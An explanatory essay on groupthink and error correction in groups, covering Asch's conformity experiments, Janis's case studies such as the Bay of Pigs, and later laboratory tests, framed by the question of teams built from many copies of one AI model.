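# Groupthink, Cognitive Diversity and Error Correction in Groups of Similar Members

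## How a group catches its own mistakes, and two ways it fails

A group corrects its errors when one member finds a fault in a shared plan and the others act on it. Committees, flight crews and research teams rely on this process, and psychologists have studied its failures since the 1950s. A company can now staff a project with many copies of a single AI model that all work toward the same goal, which raises the question of which copy, if any, would object to a bad plan.

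An instance is one running copy of a model. A language model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights, which a developer sets by training the model on vast amounts of text. Anyone who has the file can run many instances at once. Engineers add software to turn an instance into an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, divide that software into a harness, which turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back, and a scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and other services. Instances of one model have the same weights, and so the same training, but they can differ in many other ways. For example, one may have instructions to write a budget and another to audit it, or one may have the bank statements and another only a summary. Even two instances with identical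 inputs can give different answers, because the software picks words partly at random.

### Four steps from a mistake to its correction

A group of people or programs corrects a mistake in four steps. A member notices the mistake, that member tells the others, the others treat the objection as a possible reason to change their minds, and the group changes its plan. Each step depends on the one before it, so a group that does even one of them badly keeps its mistakes.

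Suppose a charity's five-member finance committee must approve next year's budget. The budget mistakenly counts a $200,000 grant twice, once under "grants" and once under "youth programme income".

In one version of the story, Maria, the newest member, spots the double count the night before the meeting. The chair opens by praising the draft, and three colleagues agree. Maria speaks last. She doubts that four experienced people could all have missed something so simple, and she thinks this would be a bad evening to look difficult, so she votes yes.

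In another version, nobody spots the mistake. All five members learned bookkeeping on the same course, which taught them to check each budget line against its own paperwork. Both lines pass because the same genuine grant letter supports each. The members would see the mistake only if they compared the lines with each other, which the course never taught them to do. They speak freely, and the vote is unanimous.

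Maria's committee suffers a conformity failure, in which a member sees the mistake, or could see it, but stays silent or gives way to the others. The process fails at the second step because Maria doesn't speak. If she had spoken and the others had dismissed her point because everyone else seemed content, it would have failed at the third. Groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's search for agreement that overrides realistic appraisal of alternatives, is mostly a theory about conformity failures. The committee from the bookkeeping course has a shared blind spot, a mistake that no member sees because all of them reason from the same training, data or assumptions. The process fails at the first step, so the other three never begin. Such errors are correlated, meaning that they occur together more often than they would if members erred independently.

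Both meetings end with five votes in favour of a budget that is $200,000 short. The secretary can tell them apart by asking each member, before the meeting, to write down the worst error in the draft privately and without consulting the others. In Maria's committee, one slip mentions the double count. In the other committee, all five slips are blank, as they would be if the budget were sound. Private, independent answers can therefore reveal disagreement that members have suppressed, but not an error they have all missed.

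The remedies differ for the same reason. A secret ballot or a chair who speaks last might have been enough for Maria. Neither would help the graduates of the bookkeeping course, nor would a sixth member from the same course. They need an auditor who works differently, or a check against the facts, such as a bank balance that comes up short in October.

### Asch's experiments

The classic evidence on conformity comes from the psychologist Solomon Asch. In the experiment described in *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), a group of young men sat in a classroom and took turns saying aloud which of three lines matched a standard line in length. All but one were confederates of the experimenter. The real subject, a student, sat next to last, so he heard nearly everyone else answer before he did. On 12 of the 18 trials, the confederates unanimously chose a line that was wrong by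 0.75 to 1.75 inches.

Asch also had 37 students judge the same lines individually, in writing. Thirty-five made no errors, and the error rate for the whole group was under 1 percent. This control rules out a blind spot, because practically anyone could see the right answer. With the first step almost certain to succeed, Asch could observe what happened at the second.

The 123 subjects who faced a majority gave wrong answers on 36.8 percent of the critical trials. About a quarter never gave in, while slightly more than a quarter were wrong on eight or more of the twelve trials.

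In *Opinions and Social Pressure*, Asch (1955) varied the number of people who opposed a subject's answer. One opponent had almost no effect, and subjects erred 3.6 percent of the time. The error rate rose to 13.6 percent with two opponents and 31.8 percent with three, but adding more made little difference, even with 15. Unanimity mattered much more than the number of opponents. When one other person in the room answered truthfully, subjects erred only a fourth as often as they did against a united majority.

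Even a dissenter who was wrong reduced conformity. In one variation, the dissenter always picked a line further off than the majority's, and the subjects' errors still fell to 9 percent. A textbook from Macmillan describes a later experiment by Allen and Levine in which the dissenter wore thick glasses and complained of not seeing the lines well; conformity fell there too. But when Asch had a truthful partner join the majority after six trials, the subjects' errors rose to about the level of people who had never had an ally. Errors rose less when the partner left the room, claiming an appointment with the dean.

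This is good news for a committee like Maria's, since one objector can free others who have already seen the fault to speak up. It doesn't help the other committee, because Asch's ally didn't show the subjects anything new. They already knew which line matched before anyone spoke.

In interviews afterwards, some of the students who had gone along with the majority said they had seen the lines correctly throughout but could not bear to stand alone. Others had quickly concluded that they were wrong. Some students came to believe the majority but kept reporting what they saw because they thought it was their duty. So conformity can stop people from reporting a mistake they have noticed, or it can also convince them that it was not a mistake.

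Deutsch and Gerard named the two pressures in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about the world. Maria's wish not to look difficult was normative, and her thought that four experienced people could hardly be wrong was informational. Informational influence is hard to train people out of because it is often reasonable.

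The distinction also shows why answers have to be independent as well as private. Asch tried a version in which the subject heard the majority and then wrote his answer down instead of announcing it. Errors fell to 12.5 percent, about a third of the usual rate. That version had only 14 subjects, and nearly all of them assumed that the experimenter would compare their answers with the majority's, so it was not fully private. Deutsch and Gerard put subjects behind partitions, where they answered by pressing buttons. This helped only modestly: out of 24 critical trials, the average subject made 5.92 errors in the majority's direction, against 7.08 face to face. (Some subjects had not understood that they were anonymous, which probably weakened the effect.) Errors fell much more when subjects wrote down their own judgement before hearing anyone else's. In the face-to-face groups, they dropped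 to 2.52 if the subject signed the sheet and handed it in, and to 1.67 if the subject kept it and threw it away. Writing an answer first seems to have reduced errors more than anonymity did. A secretary who collects slips after the discussion will miss any views that people gave up during it.

These results have held up fairly well, though at a somewhat lower level. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with students in Bern and found an error rate of 33 percent, or 25 percent when each correct answer earned a Swiss franc. They also cite an average of 25 percent across 44 close replications, from Bond and Smith's (1996) meta-analysis, *Culture and Conformity*. Bond and Smith drew on 133 studies in 17 countries and found that conformity in the United States had declined since the 1950s. Some replications have failed outright. Ušto, Drače and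 Hadžiahmetović (2019), in *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*, mention a British attempt that produced a single conforming answer in 396 trials.

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of social psychology, raises a different complaint, that teachers usually present the experiment as proof that people conform, although roughly two thirds of the answers on critical trials were independent. The complaint is fair, and it matters here because a group needs only one person to speak up, and most of Asch's subjects did so most of the time, alone against a room full of people. The experiments do establish that a member who plainly sees an error will sometimes fail to report it, even without a threat or reward for staying silent.

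### Alike in goals, in beliefs or in methods

A group can be homogeneous in what its members want, what they believe, or how they reason, and each kind of similarity affects the four steps differently.

Members who share a goal can still notice each other's mistakes. Two engineers who both want a bridge to stand can disagree about whether it will. A shared goal should also make members more willing to report a fault, since all of them lose if the plan fails. But it removes the scrutiny that comes from competing interests. If the charity's sports programme had been competing for the same money, its manager would have checked the youth programme's income line by line out of self-interest, and might well have found the second $200,000.

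There is some evidence that a common goal can also make people conform more. Deutsch and Gerard told some of their subjects that they belonged to a team, and that the five teams with the fewest errors, out of twenty, would win theatre tickets. The reward was for accuracy, so going along with a wrong answer hurt the whole team. Team members still made 12.47 conforming errors on average, compared with 5.92 among people who sat behind the same partitions but had no team. Seven of the fifteen team members said without being asked that they felt obliged to the others, while nobody in the comparison group did. The samples were small and the teams were artificial, but the result counts against the assumption that people who want the same thing will correct each other freely.

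A shared background can have a similar effect, even though it involves neither goals nor knowledge. Ušto and colleagues had Bosniak students judge the lengths of lines alongside five confederates. The students followed the wrong majority on 52 percent of critical trials when the experimenter introduced the confederates as fellow Bosniaks, and on 16 percent when he introduced them as Serbs. The confederates' ethnicity had no bearing on how well the students could see the lines. The study took place in a country that had been through the war of 1992–1995, so part of the gap may reflect distrust of Serbs rather than deference to fellow Bosniaks.

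Shared beliefs and shared methods both cause harm at the first step. If all five committee members work from one faulty spreadsheet, they share a false belief, and a member with the original bank records could correct it. The committee from the bookkeeping course had a worse problem. Its documents were accurate, but the members went wrong in how they checked them. More documents wouldn't have helped, because the members would have checked those line by line too.

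An organization built from instances of one model combines these kinds of likeness in an unusual way. Its managers can vary what the members believe about the task by giving them different documents. They can also vary roles and instructions, and give all the instances the same goal or set some to oppose others. But all the members start with the same general knowledge and habits of reasoning, because these come with the weights. Telling an instance to "act as a sceptical auditor" gives it a reason to look for faults, but it is much less clear whether this also changes how it looks for them.

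Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe teams of agents built on a single base model as the status quo, because variety costs money and standard parts are easier to maintain. They list the two failures separately and give a hypothetical example of each. In "monoculture collapse", five fraud-detection agents derived from the same model all miss a new scheme because it uses a pattern of language that the model misreads, and the system reports high confidence because all five agree. In "conformity bias", one agent on a panel planning a product launch argues early for a social-media campaign, and the others agree and drop alternatives such as trade shows and business partnerships. Running each agent alone, before it reads the others' output, would probably bring those alternatives back, but it would not help with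 the fraud scheme, which each detector misses on its own.

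## Janis's theory of groupthink and its cases, 1972–1982

The subjects in Asch's classroom were judging the lengths of lines, and little depended on their answers. Janis, who did his research at Yale, thought that related pressures had led presidents' advisers into military disasters. According to Montgomery College's *Groupthink*, William H. Whyte Jr. coined the word "groupthink" in 1952. Janis explained in a 1971 magazine article, also titled *Groupthink*, that he wanted the term to sound like the newspeak of George Orwell's *1984*. He published his book *Victims of Groupthink* in 1972 and a revised, enlarged edition in 1982.

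Janis formed his hypothesis while reading about the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba, and then looked for the same pattern in other fiascos, according to an overview of his work from Western Oregon University. Because a theory will usually fit the case that suggested it, the Bay of Pigs is a better illustration of the theory than a test of it.

### From cohesion to bad decisions

The model begins with cohesion, the members' attachment to the group and to each other. In Aldag's summary (*Groupthink*, 2022), groupthink requires at least moderate cohesion, but cohesion alone does not produce it. Faults in the group's structure make it more likely: little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushes a favourite option, no habit of making decisions methodically, or members who share a social background and an ideology. Stress makes it more likely still, especially when the members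 face a serious threat and see little hope of finding a better option than the leader's.

Under these conditions, Janis argued, members seek agreement because it protects their self-esteem and steadies their nerves. Eight symptoms follow, which the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide, sorts into Janis's three types:

- Members overestimate the group. They feel invulnerable, and they take its morality for granted.
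- They close their minds. They explain away warnings, and they think of opponents as too evil, weak or stupid to be worth understanding.
- They press each other towards uniformity. They censor their own doubts, take silence for agreement and lean on anyone who objects. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information from the leader.

A group in this state decides badly in seven ways. It considers few alternatives and neglects some of its own objectives. It does not re-examine the risks of the option it prefers or reconsider the options it rejected. It consults few experts, favours facts that support its plan, and makes no plans in case its choice fails. These faults make a bad outcome more likely but not certain, since a careless group can be lucky.

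Janis thought that as a group became more cohesive, its members felt a stronger inner reluctance to cause disunity, which inclined each of them to believe that the leader's proposal was sound. He did not think they kept quiet mainly out of fear, because he expected people who felt accepted in a close group to worry less about being punished for speaking. Groupthink is therefore harder to detect than ordinary intimidation. Maria, on the charity's finance committee, would have written the double-counted grant on a private slip, but a member who has half talked himself out of a doubt might leave the slip blank.

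The model also mixes conformity failures with shared blind spots. Self-censorship and mindguarding require someone with a doubt to suppress, whereas every member may sincerely hold a contemptuous view of the enemy. Janis listed similar backgrounds and ideologies among the structural faults, but he treated them as encouraging the search for agreement and did not separately explain the errors that similar people make without any pressure. Later writers have often used "groupthink" for both kinds of failure. *Making better decisions in groups*, for example, discusses groupthink as a loss of independence that can arise because members adapt to each other or because they were too similar to begin with.

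In a 1989 rule quoted by Aldag, Janis said that an analyst should diagnose groupthink only after finding practically all the symptoms, along with the conditions that should precede them and the defects that should follow.

### The Bay of Pigs

When John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961, the CIA was already training a brigade of Cuban exiles in Guatemala to overthrow Fidel Castro. On 28 January the defense secretary, Robert McNamara, questioned whether such a small force could achieve anything worthwhile, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on that day's discussions. The secretary of state, Dean Rusk, warned of grave political dangers throughout the Western Hemisphere.

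On 3 February the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, sent McNamara a written evaluation of the plan, which then called for a landing near the port of Trinidad. They gave it a "fair chance of ultimate success" and said it would need either a sizeable popular uprising or substantial reinforcements. Their information about the brigade was second- and third-hand. Its men had no training in landing from the sea, and only 18 of the 826 ground troops had supply duties.

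According to a chronology that the A-Mark Foundation reproduces, Kennedy told his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, in early February to bring him any disagreements between the agencies. Another entry says that Bundy reported on 8 February that the CIA and the Defense Department were enthusiastic and the State Department was much cooler.

Trinidad appealed to Kennedy partly because, if the landing failed, the men could retreat into the Escambray mountains and join the guerrillas there. But he also wanted to hide the American role, and on 11 March he turned the plan down as too conspicuous. Four days later the CIA proposed a landing in swampland about 100 miles to the west, at the Bay of Pigs, where an airstrip would make it look as though the exiles' bombers were flying from inside Cuba.

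The new site had no comparable escape route. On 29 March Kennedy asked whether the invaders could still disperse and fight as guerrillas. Richard Bissell, who ran the operation for the CIA, replied that if the landing failed the whole force would have to leave, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, a digest of the official records. Yet the Cuba Study Group, the official inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor, concluded in June that the guerrilla option had strongly influenced Kennedy and his senior officials when they approved the invasion. They had often heard that the area was guerrilla territory. The CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1961) records that the brigade, once organized, never trained as a guerrilla force. Before the landing, the planners and the brigade's leaders agreed not to discuss the fallback with anyone below battalion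 commander, to avoid defeatist talk.

Opposition to the plan was growing in the State Department. On 31 March Bowles (1961), the department's second-ranking official, told Rusk in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)* that he found the plan "profoundly disturbing". He also urged Rusk, in *A U.S. Diplomat Expresses Misgivings About the Bay of Pigs Invasion*, not to let the government go ahead because of the effort already spent. Janis reports that Rusk failed to pass on to the group Bowles's objections or those of two other officials who had learned of the plan.

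On 4 April Kennedy brought Senator William Fulbright to a meeting, and Fulbright spoke against the invasion. Janis says that Kennedy then moved to another item without asking for reactions, and that when he polled his advisers at the most crucial meeting, he did not call on Arthur Schlesinger, an aide whose misgivings he knew about. But according to General Gray's summary notes on the 4 April meeting, prepared five weeks later, Secretary of State Rusk also opposed the plan, while McNamara and two other officials approved. If the notes are right, Rusk dissented in front of the president. Two days after the meeting, he said the plan was as good as anyone could devise.

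Schlesinger is Janis's main example of self-censorship. He later reproached himself for having kept so quiet in the cabinet room, and Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, had told him at a party not to push his objections further. He was much less timid in writing. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, he warned in February that people would attribute any action, however well disguised, to the United States. In a memorandum of 5 April he told Kennedy plainly that he was against the landing, although he thought its risks only "slightly" greater than those of abandoning it. By 10 April he was offering advice on how to limit the political damage, and he suggested that subordinates tell any necessary lies so that the president would not have to.

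Kennedy's remaining doubts faded on 13 April, when Colonel Jack Hawkins, the brigade's principal military adviser, cabled that he had become more confident in it. Two days later the exiles' bombers attacked Castro's airfields but destroyed only some of his planes. On Rusk's advice, Kennedy then called off a second strike planned for dawn on the day of the landing. Bissell and a CIA colleague protested. Rusk offered to let them speak to the president, but they saw no point in doing so.

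The brigade landed on 17 April. Castro's remaining planes sank two supply ships that morning, one of them carrying ten days of reserve ammunition. The men ran short of ammunition and surrendered on the afternoon of 19 April (Cuba Study Group, 1961).

Insiders had questioned most of the assumptions behind this plan. Schlesinger had said twice that the United States could not hide its role. The Joint Chiefs had said that success depended on an uprising, and Schlesinger had called the evidence for one inconclusive. The CIA's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Hearing on Cuba* (1961) records that Rusk told senators on 1 May that the government had overestimated the chance of an uprising. Bissell had given Kennedy a correct answer about the escape route. In these instances the process broke down after the first step. Somebody had seen the problem, but the objection was too soft, reached too few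 people, or changed nothing.

The nearest thing to a shared blind spot was Castro's air force. The Joint Chiefs' February inventory of his planes listed no jets, although they warned that the air strikes could fail if he had any. He had T-33 jet trainers, which were particularly effective against the exiles' bombers. The Cuba Study Group found that the planners had not fully appreciated the T-33s, but it blamed the defeat much more on the failure to destroy them on the ground.

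### Pearl Harbor, Korea, Vietnam and Watergate

In December 1941 Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in Hawaii, learned from his intelligence chief that the navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. Kimmel joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, a landmark near Honolulu. The carriers were on their way to attack his fleet. Janis treated the laughter as a symptom of groupthink because it implied that nobody needed to take the danger signal seriously.

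It is hard to find a suppressed objection in this story, though. The officers assumed that Japan would never dare to attack Hawaii, since that would start a war it was bound to lose. The intelligence chief had the crucial fact, but nothing in Janis's account suggests that he had drawn the right conclusion from it and kept quiet. Even in a secret ballot, the officers would probably all have said that Japan would not attack. The failure at Kimmel's headquarters looks mostly like a shared mistaken assumption that a cohesive and confident staff had little reason to examine.

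The decision to advance into North Korea was similar. In the autumn of 1950 President Truman's advisers supported the advance, although China had warned through India's ambassador in Beijing that it would intervene. They thought the warning was a bluff, and Chinese troops drove the Americans back that winter. Some officials had seen the danger, including George Kennan, who had headed the State Department's planning staff. He advised against carrying the war north, but he was outside the group that made the decision. The members of that group generally seem to have sincerely believed that China would stay out, so encouraging them to speak up would have done less good than inviting Kennan in.

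Both failures appear in Vietnam. President Johnson settled much of the war's conduct at regular Tuesday lunches with a small group of advisers. In 1964, before the bombing of North Vietnam began, some policy-makers predicted that six weeks of air strikes would bring the North to peace talks. When someone asked what would happen if they didn't, the answer was that another four weeks would do it. Some doubters spoke up, and Janis describes how the group "domesticated" them. They could object as long as they stayed loyal in public and didn't challenge the group's basic assumptions. Johnson used to greet one of them, his aide Bill Moyers, as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing", a nickname that kept Moyers in the group and made his objections predictable.

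One assumption that stayed off limits to questioning was the domino theory, which held that if one Asian country fell to communism, its neighbours would follow. In *How Could Vietnam Happen*, James Thomson (1968), who had served in the State Department and the White House, traced the theory to a failure to see the strength of Asian nationalism. Janis relied heavily on Thomson, but on this point Thomson describes an error of understanding, which people can share without anyone silencing dissent.

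Janis added Watergate in the 1982 edition and came to regard it as his most impressive example. The case concerns the attempt by Richard Nixon's White House to cover up its links to a 1972 burglary at the Democratic Party's headquarters. It fits the theory awkwardly. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, cite an earlier analysis of the Nixon White House that found little evidence of cohesion in the usual sense of members liking each other. *Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) points instead to a "runaway norm" in both affairs, in which the group's standard of acceptable behaviour escalated. The cover-up also continued after Nixon listened to a warning in March 1973 from his lawyer John Dean, who had helped to run it, that there was a cancer on the presidency.

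### What Kennedy's group did differently

For contrast, Janis studied two decisions that he thought groups had made well. One was the Marshall Plan, the American programme to rebuild Western Europe's economies after the Second World War. Kennan's planning staff outlined it in about three weeks in 1947, and he encouraged his colleagues to criticise his proposals.

The other was the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Most of his advisers had also taken part in the Bay of Pigs decision, so Janis could compare nearly the same group under different procedures. This time Kennedy stayed away from some of the discussions to avoid intimidating anyone. Ermarth writes in *Book reviews of Essence of Decision*, a review for the CIA, that members argued openly and could reopen decisions the group had already made. The group recommended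 a naval blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles.

Much besides procedure had changed between 1961 and 1962. In 1961 the administration was three months old and had inherited a plan that a powerful agency supported. In 1962 it had photographs of the missiles and a recent humiliation to learn from. Ermarth notes that Janis suggested, almost in passing, that the threat of nuclear war might have made a difference. Beckner's *Decision-Making during Crisis* compared the two Cuban decisions and Kennedy's policy in Vietnam, and found that the cases with more signs of groupthink tended to have poorer decision processes. Some of that association comes from the definition, because Janis counted several poor practices as signs or products of groupthink.

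Not every historian accepts that the missile crisis was a model of open debate. Qureshi (2026), in *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, argues that Kennedy's advisers wrongly assumed the missiles were part of a Soviet scheme against West Berlin. In this account, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was responding to American missiles in Turkey and covert operations against Cuba. Qureshi adds that the White House smeared Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, as an appeaser because he favoured a peaceful settlement without a blockade. If Qureshi is right about Berlin, better procedures gave the group more responses to choose from but did not correct its false premise. The outcome was good anyway, so the error attracted less attention than those of 1961.

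Janis turned the practices he admired into nine recommendations. Five of them are meant to draw out doubts that members already have:

- The leader asks every member to be a critic, and accepts criticism himself.
- The leader does not announce a preference at the start.
- At least one member plays devil's advocate, arguing against the majority, whenever the group evaluates its options. (Psychologists later tested this role in experiments.)
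- The group sometimes splits into subgroups under different chairs.
- After a provisional decision, it holds a "second-chance" meeting at which everyone airs any remaining doubts.

The other four bring in knowledge or ideas that the group may lack. Separate teams work on the same question under different leaders. Members try out the group's thinking on trusted colleagues in their own departments. Outside experts attend meetings and challenge the core members. When the issue involves a rival, the group spends a long session studying warning signals from the rival and writing alternative scenarios of its intentions.

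A second-chance meeting in April 1961 might have helped Schlesinger say aloud what he had written and led somebody to ask again about the escape route. But it would not have revealed the importance of Castro's jets, which everyone in the group had overlooked. Kennedy needed an outsider with better information to point that out, just as Kimmel needed one who understood how the war looked from Tokyo. Janis recommended consulting outsiders but gave no advice on finding ones whose assumptions differed from the group's. He also acknowledged that open criticism can hurt feelings and prolong debate in an emergency, and that each additional adviser might leak information.

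### Kramer's political explanation

By the late 1990s, scholars had access to declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that were unavailable to Janis when he first wrote. The psychologist Roderick Kramer used them in 1998 to re-examine the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions, and found that much of the new evidence did not support Janis's account. Kramer argued that Kennedy and Johnson judged their options mainly by the political consequences and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage their reputations. He thought the advisers' wish to preserve a friendly group mattered less than Janis had claimed.

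Janis had considered a similar explanation. Ermarth lists political necessity among four "official explanations" of the Bay of Pigs that Janis rejected, along with the administration's inexperience, the secrecy that kept experts out, and the advisers' concern for their own reputations. But the records support much of Kramer's argument. Kennedy gave up the Trinidad plan because it looked too American. He cancelled the air strike partly because of worry about a United Nations debate on Cuba. He was also reluctant to disband the brigade, because critics could then accuse him of throwing away the last good chance to remove Castro. Each choice gave up some chance of military success for a political benefit, and bolder advisers might not have talked him out of it.

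The same reading may apply even better to Johnson. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, which links the war to his programme of domestic reform, describes him as leading the country into what he knew was quicksand. If he did know, he accepted the risk for the sake of another goal, and more dissent would have told him little that was new. In that case, the decision was neither a conformity failure nor a shared blind spot.

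Political calculation explains why Kennedy wanted an inconspicuous landing at the Bay of Pigs, but not why he and his senior officials failed to grasp its disadvantages. A public defeat within three days was close to the worst political result for Kennedy, and he had nothing to gain from mistakenly believing that the men could escape to the hills.

Part of the answer is administrative. The Cuba Study Group found that senior officials had directed the operation through improvised meetings, without written plans to consult or any arrangement for recording decisions. The Joint Chiefs reviewed the changes piecemeal, and individual chiefs understood important features differently. They had said that they preferred Trinidad, but this apparently never reached the senior civilians, who mistook the chiefs' acquiescence in the new plan for approval. Gleijeses (2009), in *Ships in the Night*, concluded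 from documents and interviews with participants that the CIA and the White House had misunderstood each other while assuming that they agreed on what was meant. Janis's theory describes an amiable circle, but the Joint Chiefs and the CIA belonged to separate organizations with their own interests, and they could misread each other without being especially close.

Janis's account holds up best as a description of how doubts get lost. Schlesinger argued against the Bay of Pigs invasion on paper but said little in the meetings, Bissell and his colleague declined to take their protest to the president, and the civilians mistook acquiescence for support. These episodes are good evidence that able people with access to the leader can fail to press a serious objection, whether or not Janis's full causal chain from cohesion to fiasco is correct.

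The evidence that team spirit was the cause is much weaker. Robert Kennedy had told Schlesinger that the president's mind was made up, and Schlesinger may have deferred for that reason. He might have done the same in a cabinet whose members disliked each other. Separating the two explanations would require comparing groups that differ in cohesion but face the same problem under the same leader, and Janis's cases included no such groups.

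## Tests of groupthink in laboratories and archives, 1973–2010

Experiments can compare close-knit groups with other groups facing the same problem, which Janis's cases did not allow, but few researchers have tried this. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies of groupthink in the theory's first 25 years. Janis's work was cited far more often than it was tested. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) found more than 700 citations of it in the three and a half years to June 1992.

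### Why the theory is hard to test

Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, counts 24 variables in the groupthink model. Seven of them are conditions that should bring on groupthink, according to Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*. Setting each of these to high or low would give an experimenter 128 combinations to compare. Ten groups of four people for each combination would require 5,120 volunteers, and the largest experiment in Rose's tables had 472. In practice, researchers vary only two or three of the conditions.

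It isn't clear what effect two of the theory's conditions should have by themselves. Turner and Pratkanis describe a "strict" reading, on which groupthink appears only when every condition is present, and an "additive" reading, on which each added condition strengthens it. They found no published support for either. They also describe a "liberal" reading, on which the result depends on the particular mix of conditions. This reading fits the evidence better but rules out very few possible results.

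The symptoms are hard to measure because most of them are private. An observer can't see a member decide not to speak, so researchers use questionnaires. One commercial questionnaire, the Groupthink Index, has five questions about each of the eight symptoms. If the five questions measure the same thing, answers to them should rise and fall together. Statisticians measure this agreement with a number called alpha, for which .70 is a common minimum. Esser reports that among 284 people the alphas for the separate symptoms ran from .02 to .46. A group may also misreport itself honestly. Johnson's advisers, for example, could have said that they tolerated dissent and pointed to Bill Moyers as evidence.

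Case studies have a different weakness because researchers usually start with a disaster and then look for groupthink in it. Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who know a group failed will infer that it worked badly. Rose summarized 17 case studies and wrote that every one had found evidence of groupthink, but this overstates the support in Kramer's political account of the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam.

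### Directive leaders and groups of friends

Matie Flowers ran the first well-known experiment on groupthink in 1977, with 160 people in 40 groups. Each group discussed a high school facing a shortage of money, a possible teachers' strike and an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. Half the groups consisted of friends and half of strangers. Flowers trained some leaders to invite opinions and others to press for their own solution and a unanimous decision. She also gave each member facts that nobody else in the group had, so she could count how many came up in the discussion.

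In Flowers's experiment, groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the facts. Friendship among the members made no difference. Flowers suggested that a revised theory of groupthink might drop cohesion as a critical variable.

Carrie Leana's 1985 experiment had a similar design, with 208 students in 52 groups. Her cohesive groups had worked together in a class for 15 weeks, while the others were made up of strangers. Each group had 20 minutes to decide which employees a struggling company should lay off. Groups with directive leaders again proposed and discussed fewer solutions. When such a leader announced a preference early, the group tended to accept it, even though its members privately agreed with the leader's solution less than members of the other groups did.

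Cohesion reduced self-censorship in Leana's experiment, contrary to Janis's theory. The strangers kept more of their facts to themselves than the classmates did. Esser lists two later studies in which members of cohesive groups also reported less self-censorship. Leana had handed out the facts herself and could check whether people mentioned them, so her result can't be explained by saying, as Janis might have, that members of close groups lose their doubts and so have nothing to censor.

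Part of the trouble may be that "cohesion" covers several things. To create it, experimenters have relied on friendship, offered a prize for the best group, or told strangers that their personalities matched. Esser describes a 1994 meta-analysis of nine laboratory studies, in which Mullen and colleagues found no overall relationship between cohesion and decision quality. They also found tentative evidence that large groups decide worse when members are bound by liking for each other rather than by commitment to the task. Rose's tables include a 1993 experiment by Bernthal and Insko with a similar result.

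Janis's claim about leadership has fared better in tests. Esser counts four laboratory studies that supported it and one with mixed results. *Testing the groupthink model* reports a later experiment in which groups whose leaders promoted a favourite solution showed more symptoms of groupthink, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Choosing members predisposed to conform did not produce the expected effect.

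Aldag and Fuller think this evidence proves less than it seems to, because a leader who pushes one option and discourages discussion of the others will almost by definition produce an "incomplete survey of alternatives", one of Janis's seven defects. Their objection applies to the counts of solutions but not to Leana's finding on private disagreement, since the definition of a directive leader does not require members to think the leader is wrong. A larger problem is that, although the experiments show that a domineering leader narrows discussion, they do not show that this leads to worse decisions. Flowers did not measure whether her groups decided well, and Turner and Pratkanis say that the experiments on leadership and cohesion found no damage to performance.

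### An experiment that did produce bad decisions

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, tried to give the theory a better chance. They put 180 students into 60 groups of three and varied cohesion and threat separately. Members of the cohesive groups wore name tags with a group name such as "Barracuda" and spent five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups listed their differences. To create a threat, the experimenters set up a video camera and told students that recordings of poorly performing groups would be shown in training courses on campus and in companies.

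In the task, a team that assembles car instrument panels has fallen behind because work piles up at the station of an ageing colleague called Joe. Coders scored each solution from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1, because none were available in the case. Most groups drift towards removing Joe from the station, which scored 3. Rotating the workers every hour, so that work doesn't pile up, scored 7. The students also listed the solutions that their group had discussed and rejected, and the coders scored those on the same scale.

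| Condition | Average score of the chosen solution | Average score of the rejected solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and cohesion | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Threat only | 3.87 | 2.43 |
| Cohesion only | 3.40 | 2.02 |
| Neither | 2.32 | 2.58 |

Groups with both threat and cohesion chose poor solutions, as Janis would expect. Groups with only threat or only cohesion chose better ones, so cohesion is not harmful in itself. The difference between the first and third rows was not statistically significant. Groups with neither did just as badly as groups with both. Janis had suggested that people with no attachment to each other might bargain to win instead of solving the problem, but this would be a different cause of bad decisions from groupthink.

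The rejected solutions offer only a hint about which step failed. In the groups with both threat and cohesion, the discarded ideas scored higher on average than the chosen ones. This looks more like a failure to choose the better ideas the groups already had than a shared blind spot. However, Turner and colleagues did not test that comparison, and the overall pattern among the rejected solutions was not statistically significant at the usual level.

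The symptoms of groupthink did not appear where Janis's theory predicts them. Members of cohesive groups felt slightly more comfortable raising objections, and neither cohesion nor threat changed how many alternatives people considered or how much information they wanted. The groups reached bad decisions without going through the stages Janis described. In a further experiment, threatened, cohesive groups made better decisions when the experimenters gave them an excuse for doing badly. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a joint effort to protect the group's good image, and that members have less need to protect it when they can blame something else for a poor result.

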